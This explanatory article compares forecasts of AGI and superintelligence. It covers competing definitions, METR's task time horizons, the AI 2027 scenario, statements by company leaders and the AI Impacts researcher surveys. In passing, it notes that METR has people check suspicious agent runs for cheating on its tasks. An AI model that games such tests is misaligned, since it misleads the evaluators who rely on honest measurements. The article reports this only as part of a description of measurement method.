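# Forecasts of superintelligence by 2050 and policy schedules that assume AGI by 2030

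## What AGI and superintelligence forecasts put a date on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Researchers, forecasters and the heads of AI companies have predicted that AGI will arrive anywhere from the next few years to after 2100, and superintelligence anywhere from the same moment as AGI to decades later. Some policy plans base their schedules on AGI arriving around 2030.

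The dates are hard to compare because forecasters define AGI differently, quote different points of their own probability estimates, and in many cases assume there will be no wars, bans or slowdowns. When the outlet Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, 22.3% answered that AGI already exists and 3.9% that nobody can build it, according to a Romanian news report, Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The sample is small, but the poll used a single definition of AGI (a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person), and that definition is loose enough to allow both answers.

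### The definitions, tried on one system

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list eight definitions of AGI and closely related concepts. The definition they mainly use is systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level, which is close to the wording of OpenAI's charter. It doesn't specify which work qualifies or how much of it counts as "most".

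Other forecasters have tried to define the term precisely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines it as a system on commercial sale that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job. The system may cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The forecasting firm FutureSearch is stricter about price, requiring that most purely cognitive labour be automatable at better quality, higher speed and lower cost than people offer. On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, the AGI question has four conditions, including robotic manipulation. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours calls that test both too strict and too lax, since one system could fail for lack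 of robotics and another could pass without being able to do most remote jobs.

Since 2016, the group AI Impacts has run a series of surveys asking researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, define HLMI as achieved "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", excluding tasks where being human is itself the qualification, such as sitting on a jury. In the same surveys, AI Impacts asks other respondents about full automation of labour, the point at which, for any occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people.

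In the latest AI Impacts survey, fielded in December 2024 and published in September 2026, the even-odds date was 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for the automation of all occupations, as the Hungarian news site Portfolio reported in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Yet the two milestones sound like nearly the same event, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues found a similar gap in 2023 and could not account for it. Perhaps thinking through particular jobs first, such as truck driver or surgeon, makes people more cautious, or perhaps "occupation" brings physical work to mind and "task" does not.

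Older work uses the same label for a weaker milestone. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) polled experts about machines that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", with no condition on cost. The RAND review quotes that definition while reporting results from the AI Impacts survey, so readers can't tell from the label alone which milestone respondents were forecasting.

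The term "transformative AI" defines AI by its effects. Sarma and colleagues trace it to Holden Karnofsky of the foundation Open Philanthropy, who used it in 2016 for AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters often quantify this change, for example as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Usage of the term also varies. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed the philosopher Toby Ord in 2026, describes Ord's version as AI that can take over the world and at least double scientific progress.

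Definitions of superintelligence also vary. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines it as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked about machines "vastly better than humans at all professions", and counted a vast advantage in price as enough. A machine with ordinary human skill at a thousandth of human cost would therefore meet AI Impacts' definition but not the AI Futures Project's.

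To illustrate the differences, suppose a company sells software that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals at nine-tenths of the tasks in every desk job. The software has no robot body and costs ten times as much to run as those professionals cost to employ.

| Target | Does the system qualify? |
|---|---|
| AGI, in the charter's wording | Yes, if desk work makes up "most" valuable work; price plays no part |
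| AGI, Forecasting Research Institute | No: ten times human cost exceeds the limit of five |
| AGI, FutureSearch | No: it costs more than people do |
| AGI, Metaculus | No: it cannot handle objects |
| HLMI and full automation of labour | No: too expensive, and it does no physical work |
| Transformative AI | Unclear: it depends on how many firms will pay ten times over |
| Superintelligence, AI Futures Project | No: good professionals are a lower bar than the best humans |

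If the system's running cost falls while its skill stays the same, it meets the Forecasting Research Institute's definition once the cost has halved. It also meets FutureSearch's definition once the cost drops below a human salary, provided it is faster than a human. It still doesn't meet the definition of HLMI, which requires machines that can do plumbing. Forecasters using different definitions can therefore give dates years apart for the same technology and all be correct.

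### Median, mode and the long tail

A careful forecaster spreads probability over many years. The mode is the most likely year. The median is the year by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened, and the 10% and 90% points are defined the same way. In Müller and Bostrom's poll, the median respondent's 50% point fell between 2040 and 2050, and the 90% point was 2075.

AI Impacts builds its curves from three numbers per respondent. Half of the respondents name the years by which they think HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The other half give the probability that it will arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years. Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution, a standard lopsided curve, to each person's answers and then average the curves. The form of the question greatly affects the results. In 2023, respondents who named years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while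 those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues do not know which form is more accurate, so they weight the two equally.

The gamma curve also makes it easy to see why the mode tends to come before the median. Take one with a shape of 2 and a scale of 10 years, starting in 2026. The chance that AGI has arrived after *t* years is then

1 − (1 + *t*/10) · e^(−*t*/10).

The probability per year peaks after ten years, so the mode is 2036, but the cumulative probability by then is only 26%. It reaches 10% in 2031, 50% around 2043 (after 16.8 years) and 90% in about 2065. A forecaster with this curve can correctly say that 2036 is the most likely year for AGI and that AGI will probably come later. The curve is lopsided because AGI cannot arrive before today, which limits how much earlier good luck can bring it, while a serious obstacle can delay it by decades.

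Readers who confuse a forecast's most likely (modal) year with its median can badly misjudge the forecast. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. In a note added in November 2025, the team said that 2027 had been their modal year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. Scott Alexander had already said this at the launch, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The median of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, but the team kept 2027 because it was still his mode and changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggested treating the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

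Despite the note, several newspapers reported early in 2026 that the group had pushed its forecast back, and they measured the delay from 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) objects that The Guardian, The Independent and others had compared an old mode with a new figure of a different kind. Kokotajlo's median for AGI did move later, from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2030 in January 2026, but that delay starts from a later year than the headlines implied. The new figure in the press reports was the output of a model with every input set to its middle value, which can differ considerably from the median of many simulated runs.

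Ord advises considering the whole probability distribution. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he argues that lasting disagreement among well-informed people calls for a broad distribution, because a narrow one implies almost no chance that a peer with a different view is closer to the truth. He adds that many of those peers hold broad distributions themselves. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, Wiblin reports, but Ord cannot rule out its arrival within nine months.

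### Conditional dates

Many published dates hold only if something else happens first. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is a good case. Its median expert gives an 80% chance that most panellists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Assuming that they do, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Someone who wants the plain chance of AGI by 2050 has to multiply: 0.8 × 0.5 gives 40%. By 2065 it is 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%, so the unconditional even-odds date lies somewhere between the two years. (The calculation is rough, since the median answers to separate questions need not belong to the same person.)

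Other conditions concern how AI development proceeds. AI Impacts tells respondents to assume, for HLMI, that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". It gives no such instruction for full automation of labour, which may explain part of the gap between the two dates. The AI Futures Project labels the forecasts in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) as conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible, which excludes a deliberate slowdown. If a policy plan used such a date and succeeded in slowing AI development, the date would be too early.

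### Feasible, built, widely used

AI Impacts tells its respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". For questions on single tasks, it counts a task as feasible if a top lab with ample resources would need under a year to build a system that does it, should the lab decide to try. By this definition, a milestone can be feasible before anyone has built the system.

Sarma and colleagues separate three later stages. First, a capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Then firms and the public use it in products and workflows. Measurable effects on productivity, jobs or national security come last. The intervals between stages may be long. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector trailed adoption by two to four decades. The intervals may also be short, since people can adopt software without rebuilding factories, and ChatGPT had 100 million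 users within two months. Computer scientists mostly forecast when a capability will exist and economists mostly forecast its effects, so a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major impact on labour until 2045 may both be right.

The RAND review, which language models mostly drafted under human direction, misses this distinction. It describes full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, a reading the survey's wording rules out. Some respondents may have made the same mistake, as Grace and colleagues suspect. If so, the late dates for full automation of labour are partly forecasts of a slower event than the one in the question.

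### Where the dates come from

Sarma and colleagues sort the main forecasting methods by their raw material, and with one subdivision their scheme covers nearly every date in circulation.

- Researcher surveys collect dates or probabilities from large numbers of people who publish on AI.
- Forecasting panels put questions repeatedly to a chosen group of experts, or of superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments. (The RAND review counts expert panels among the surveys.)
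- Prediction platforms and markets pool the forecasts or bets of anyone who takes part, and reward accuracy.
- Trend extrapolation extends a measured series, such as the computing power that goes into training or the length of task that AI can complete.
- Models turn assumptions about computing power, research effort and AI's own contribution to research into a distribution of dates.
- Scenarios trace one possible course of events in detail, so that planners can see what it would demand of them.

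What a forecast puts a date on depends partly on its method. A forecasting platform needs a question that someone can eventually mark as resolved, so it has to narrow AGI to a checklist. Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes platform dates earlier than survey dates. A trend line rests on solid data, but someone still has to decide which point on it would count as general intelligence.

The first question is when AGI and superintelligence are likely to arrive, under definitions that people can compare. The second is how much a policy schedule, which sets years for passing laws and building safeguards, should depend on the answer.

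## The case for AGI around 2030

People who expect AGI around 2030 mostly start from the trend in the length of tasks that AI models can complete without help. That length has doubled every few months since 2019, and about seven more doublings from the last model measured would reach projects that take a skilled person a full working year. They argue that the causes of this growth will last at least a few more years. Many also expect AI systems to speed up AI research.

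Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, argued in a March 2025 article that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. He named four drivers of progress. Companies pretrain models on more data with more computing power. They use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, to improve its reasoning. They let models compute for longer before answering (test-time compute), and they build software around a model, known as scaffolding, so that it can use tools and work through long tasks as an "agent". Todd expected all four to keep working through 2028. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) judges that they have done so up to now and that about half of the capability levels he had projected for the end of 2026 were too low. The faster progress of 2024 continued, but in early 2025 he could not tell whether it would,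 so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one.

The four drivers are reasons to expect improvement, but forecasting a date requires a quantity that has been measured over several years. Most people who expect AGI around 2030 use the time horizons published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The AI Futures Project has called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes this judgement, then criticises how people use the measure.

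### How METR measures time horizons

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains that the measure uses task length because AI agents seem to have more trouble stringing many actions together than performing any single step.

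To find a horizon, METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, times them on the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful attempts. It then gives an AI agent six runs at each task, scores the runs automatically, and has people check suspicious ones for cheating. Finally it fits a logistic curve, which gives the chance of success on a task that takes people a time *t*:

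P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, because a task of that length gives a success rate of 1/(1 + 1), and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put its 50% horizon at "at least 16 hours". Its 80% horizon is about 4 hours, as the technology writer Ramez Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. If the 50% horizon is 16 hours, four times the 80% horizon, then β is about 1 and the model would complete a 32-hour task about a third of the time.

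A horizon measures task difficulty, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent works for two hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent also doesn't have an even chance of success on each task at its horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

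| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
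| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (evaluation) | at least 16 hours | |

The first five values come from METR (2026), which in January re-estimated 14 models on an enlarged suite of 228 tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. In March, METR (2026) fixed a modelling mistake, lowering the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), by Ajeya Cotra of METR.

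The estimated doubling time of the horizon depends on the starting year. In the January release, METR found a doubling time of 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. The 89-day rate describes the most recent progress, but it relies on the fewest models, and METR published no confidence interval for it. The older, smaller task suite had given 109 days for the same period, so the rate also depends on the choice of tasks.

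### From 16 hours to a working year

A full-time employee works roughly 2,000 hours a year. That is about 125 times Mythos Preview's 16-hour horizon, so reaching a one-year horizon would take about seven doublings. Counting from March 2026, the three rates give the dates in the middle column below. The right-hand column starts from the 4-hour horizon at 80% success, which adds two doublings.

| Doubling time | One working year at 50% success | One working year at 80% success |
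|---|---|---|
| 89 days | late 2027 | spring 2028 |
| about 4 months | mid-2028 | spring 2029 |
| about 7 months | spring 2030 | mid-2031 |

Even at the slowest of the three rates, the 50% line reaches a working year in 2030. This is the main reason people who trust the trend find AGI around 2030 plausible even if the recent acceleration fades.

The calculation assumes that the trend will hold for another seven doublings, almost as many as the eight or so METR has measured since GPT-4 came out in March 2023. It also assumes that a 50% success rate is enough, but someone handing over a year-long project would probably want better odds. On a curve with a β of 1, the 99% horizon of Mythos Preview would be only about ten minutes, and at four months per doubling it would reach a working year in autumn 2030. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very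 short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the results, but it expects them to follow a similar trend.

The third assumption is that METR's tasks represent real work. Nearly all of them involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential growth in other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, but from very different starting levels. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. A model with a one-year software horizon might therefore still fail every definition of AGI that forecasters use. People who expect AGI around 2030 usually respond that such a model would speed up AI research, so the missing abilities would soon follow.

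A second trend gives similar results. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score, so it can keep rising after models have mastered any one test. It has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Naam writes that about five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon among the models METR has measured. At 14 points a year the horizon would double every 4.3 months, and at 16.4 points every 3.7 months, which favours the middle row of the table. The two trends are not fully independent, because the five-point rule comes from METR's horizons. Nobody has checked the rule above the level where those horizons become unreliable.

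### AI 2027 and the automated coder

The AI Futures Project used METR's trend in a fuller forecast. In *AI 2027*, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its coding and then its research, and has superintelligence before the end of 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the story one period at a time and rewrote it from scratch after discarding the first version. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Eli Lifland, a member of the team, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that a vague story is more likely to come true, but that working through a specific one can be useful even if it is unlikely. The team therefore aimed for the most plausible story at that level of detail.

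The group uses a nearer milestone, the automated coder, for its regular forecasts. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's original model used METR's horizons to estimate how much effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) such a system would need.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, reports that Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the three months after the end of 2025. Lifland's median moved by a similar amount, from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). The two are on the same team and used the same model and data, but their medians were still two years apart.

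During 2025 the group's dates had moved the other way. "Things seem to be going somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario," Kokotajlo wrote in a post quoted in The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*. The group's new model then put superintelligence at 2034. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), describes a similar disappointment. Greenblatt had seen reasonably good arguments that much larger reinforcement learning runs could bring an eight-hour horizon by August of that year. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes on the task suite METR then used. He judged that progress in 2025 had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps.

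When the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier again in 2026, the first reason it gave was its switch to METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite. On that suite, METR's time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend between them steeper. Some of the 18-month shift in the forecast therefore came from remeasuring old models. In August, the group relied less on METR's suite and added evidence on revenue and on how much AI speeds up its users' work, which moved its dates only slightly earlier (AI Futures Project, 2026).

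### Company leaders and Metaculus

The heads of the leading AI companies give dates no later than 2030, though for different levels of AI capability. The Indian broadcaster NDTV collected several of their statements in May 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected AGI in 2029 or 2030. NDTV defines AGI as AI that matches or surpasses people across virtually all cognitive tasks. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in February 2026 that AI could reach "superintelligence" within two years. Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought systems "better than humans at almost everything" should arrive not much later than 2027. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, defined AGI in 2024 as AI "smarter than the smartest human" and expected it within two years, which would have meant 2026. Musk and Altman set a higher bar than Hassabis but named earlier years, so different definitions can't explain the disagreement.

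All four run companies that benefit when investors believe AGI is close. 80,000 Hours adds that people who lead AGI companies are likely to be optimistic about AGI in the first place. It still gives their views some weight, because they see the next generation of models before anyone else and have recently been among the most accurate forecasters, though somewhat too optimistic. It guesses that progress will be slower than they expect, perhaps by only a few years.

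Some people who have left the companies, or never worked for them, name even earlier dates. Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away, according to NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away* (2026). He also called AI's abilities "spiky", since AI is already superhuman in parts of mathematics but still weak in aspects of common sense. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), published on 19 November by the military news site Defense One, reports that experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027, because AI is speeding up research and could create a runaway loop. Earlier that month, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year before, which Luisa Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* changed some experts' minds. "Could be"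 and "as soon as" describe the early end of what someone thinks possible, so these statements don't show that anyone's median date is 2027.

Forecasters on Metaculus have less at stake in the answer. In February 2026 they gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, using the website's four-part definition. Both dates were two years later than they had been a year earlier. Since 2020, however, when the median forecast was 50 years away, the expected date has moved much earlier. According to 80,000 Hours, Metaculus probably attracts people who are unusually interested in AI, which may make its dates too early. Taken at face value, the forecasts imply a 25% to 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2030.

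### The ceiling of the task suite

METR's suite can no longer measure the best models well. Estimating the task length at which a model fails half the time requires tasks that the model often fails, and the suite now has few of those for the strongest models. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The lengths of the long tasks are also uncertain. Of the 31 that should take a person eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five by January and estimated the rest. Cotra's interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, spans more than three and a half doublings. At four months per doubling, using one end of the interval instead of the other would move the date of a one-year horizon by about 15 months.

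Defenders of the trend can answer that the date depends much more on the doubling time than on the exact level of any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results to allow for failed human attempts and uncertain task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A plausible systematic error in the human times could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that is only 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the four-month rate. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

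*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through the easier range between 2023 and early 2025, so the doubling times that METR calculates from those years may overstate how fast AI was improving.

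However, the easy stretch below 30 minutes can't account for the growth since then. The time horizon rose from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 16 hours for Mythos Preview in March 2026, which is four doublings in 13 months. That is still a doubling every three to four months, though METR's measurements are weakest at the upper end of this range.

Gregory Lewis (2026) takes the argument about scale further in *General capability*, arguing that no measure of AI capability has even units, as temperature does in degrees Celsius, so such measures can't establish that AI is "improving exponentially". The forecast can partly withstand this objection because it needs the horizon, in human hours, to keep doubling at the same pace, but doesn't need each doubling to be an equal gain in ability. However, if later doublings require more improvement than earlier ones, a steady rate of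 research progress would produce slower and slower doublings.

METR has responded to the ceiling by building harder tests. On 20 November 2026 it published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that they "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that calls for judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

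### Benchmark tasks and real work

Few jobs consist of the kind of task that METR can score automatically. METR itself describes its tasks as "cleaner" than most paid work, which usually involves other people and goals that no program can check. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. The people METR timed were also new to each task, as a new employee or a freelancer would be. Naam writes that someone who already knows a project may finish the same job much faster, by some estimates up to ten times faster. An eight-hour horizon is therefore much less than a day of an experienced employee's work.

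Naam's main evidence comes from inside the companies. He calculates that, on the research tasks staff actually give AI, models succeed 80% of the time at tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he allowed for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Extrapolating from METR's chart through Epoch's index would give figures 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google.

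By itself, a gap of this size would delay the forecast without refuting it. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so the delay would be about 20 months if horizons double every four months, or about three years if they double every seven. Naam acknowledges that *AI 2027* also said real-world horizons might be well below benchmark ones. His more serious objection is that the gap is widening. He finds that between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly than either METR's trend or the scenario would predict.

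OpenAI's figures are less discouraging at lower rates of success. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work that would take four to eight. Agents in October did better on the longer tasks than agents in March had done on tasks half as long. If success of one in four or one in three is enough, the length of real task that AI can handle more than doubled in seven months, which at least matches METR's long-run trend. Agents also did much better at some kinds of work than others, succeeding at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but 25% of jobs writing code for the systems that run finished models. As *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* notes, OpenAI warns that staff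 may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved, so some of the change in success rates may come from a different mix of tasks.

The reliability the work requires therefore matters more to the forecast than the simple calculation implies. From Naam's 16 minutes in October 2026, models need about 13 doublings to reach a working year at 80% success. If real work follows the four-month rate, they will get there in early 2031, still close to the original forecast. At seven months per doubling, they will get there in spring 2034, or later if reliability on real tasks improves as slowly as Naam's summer figures indicate.

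## The case for the 2040s or about 2050

In the largest surveys of AI researchers and on a standing panel of experts, the dates given for a 50% chance of human-level AI fall in the 2040s and 2050s. These forecasts answer a broader question than the one METR's trend addresses. AI Impacts asks about every task and the Forecasting Research Institute about every desk job, so someone can accept that AI will soon complete year-long software projects and still answer 2050.

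### The AI Impacts surveys since 2016

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers nearly identical questions four times over eight years. In that period, their pooled forecast of when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will have a 50% chance of existing moved 19 years earlier.

| Fielded | 50% chance of HLMI by | Years away at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 or 2060 | 37 or 38 |
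| October 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

Portfolio gives 2059 for the 2022 survey, while AI Impacts gave 2060 for it when publishing the 2023 results. Most of the change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a fourteen-month period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. AI Impacts also surveyed authors from six publication venues in 2023, up from two, so new kinds of respondent may explain part of that change. The wider pool can't explain the next change, because the 2024 survey drew on the same six venues and its date was still five years earlier than the 2023 survey's.

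For that latest survey, AI Impacts emailed researchers at 19,874 addresses who had published in 2023 at one of five leading conferences or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. About 10% (2,052 people) replied. AI Impacts then removed those it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 respondents.

The pooled forecast from the 2023 survey gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, but with a very wide spread of possible dates. In the journal version of the results, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart also report a 10% chance by 2027. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, applied the original method to the same data and got a 20% chance by 2031 and an 80% chance by 2110. These figures are for HLMI, which is a harder target than most definitions of AGI.

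Forecasts of dates in the 2040s also predate today's language models. Müller and Bostrom polled four groups in 2012 and 2013. The median 50% date was 2040 among people who had attended conferences on AGI, 2048 among participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and 2050 among both members of the Greek AI association and the hundred most-cited AI authors. Their milestone was easier than HLMI, so the dates aren't directly comparable with those of AI Impacts. The groups can still be compared with one another, and the median date among people who had chosen to attend a conference about AGI was ten years earlier than among the most-cited authors.

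### How the answers become one date

Adamczewski used the raw answers from the 2023 survey instead of the average of the curves that AI Impacts fitted to them. The table below gives the median answer, followed in brackets by the range covering the middle 70% of respondents.

| Answer given in 2023 | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 (7 to 50) | 70 (20 to 200) |
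| Chance within 20 years | 30% (4% to 75%) | 2% (0% to 30%) |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (full automation) | 50% (10% to 95%) | 10% (0% to 60%) |

About one in seven of the respondents who named years gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within seven years, and about one in seven thought it would take 50 years or more to reach even odds. Any single date leaves out most of this disagreement and depends on how the analyst pools the answers.

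For each calendar year, AI Impacts averages the probabilities from respondents' curves. It doesn't average the years themselves because some respondents entered such large numbers that the mean wait for a 50% chance of full automation is about 784,000 years. An alternative is to take the median of the probabilities for each year.

Suppose three researchers give HLMI a 90%, 20% and 10% chance of arriving by 2040, and a 100%, 85% and 25% chance of arriving by 2080. The average is 40% by 2040 and 70% by 2080, while the median is 20% by 2040 and 85% by 2080. The optimist raises the average in the early years, and the sceptic lowers it in the later ones. Adamczewski found this pattern for every milestone he plotted, so averaging gives very early and very late arrival more chance than the typical respondent would accept. In the raw answers, for instance, the average chance of HLMI within ten years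 was 18%, but the median was 10%. The one-in-five chance by 2031 therefore comes largely from a minority who were quite sure HLMI would arrive early.

Averaging probabilities also takes little account of how strongly people doubt something. If one researcher gives a 1% chance and another 10%, the average is 5.5%. If the first becomes ten times more doubtful and says 0.1%, the average drops only to 5.05%. Some statisticians would instead take the geometric mean of the odds, which would make the result fall from 3.2% to 1.0%. Adamczewski could not apply this rule to the survey as it stood, because many of the fitted curves are practically zero or one in any given year, and a single zero makes the whole result zero.

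The gamma curve is a smaller problem. It has only two parameters, so it usually can't fit all three of a person's answers exactly. In one bad case, it turned a 90% chance within 150 years into 99.98%. But when Adamczewski replaced it with curves that match every answer exactly, the pooled dates hardly changed.

### Tasks and occupations, 56 years apart

Earlier rounds of the survey also showed a gap like the one between 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for full automation of labour. AI Impacts remarked that the two questions "as always" drew very different answers in the previous round, and thezvi called that round "full of contradictions" in *AI Impacts Survey*.

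The order of the dates is harder to defend than the distance between them. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, then someone could build a machine to carry out any occupation, so full automation, as AI Impacts defines it, should come no later than HLMI. No respondent contradicted themselves, because AI Impacts randomly assigns each person to one question or the other. But random assignment also means the two groups should hold similar views on average, so the gap must come from the questions and how AI Impacts presents them.

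AI Impacts thinks the differences in definition and wording contribute. Adamczewski's plots of individual forecasts from 2023 offer another clue. Forecasts for full automation by 2080 and by 2100 fell into two clusters, one near zero and one near certainty, but forecasts for HLMI did not. Perhaps one cluster was forecasting feasibility and the other adoption, although researchers who read the question the same way could also disagree this much. Either way, a pooled date around 2100 is roughly the year when the two clusters balance, and few respondents may have expected full automation in that year.

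Adamczewski proposes pooling the answers about tasks and occupations into one forecast. Using the median, he gets a 20% chance of automation by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. He would rather people quoted the 20% and 80% dates than the 50% date. Even those two dates don't show how much the individual forecasts differ. A quarter of them gave automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. He has only moderate confidence that pooling the two questions is an improvement, and very low confidence that the median is better than the average.

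The 2073 date is a compromise between two sets of replies that can't both be right, so it would be a mistake to treat it as the true answer. But it does show how much people leave out when they cite the HLMI date alone. Adamczewski found that they cite that date far more often than the one for full automation.

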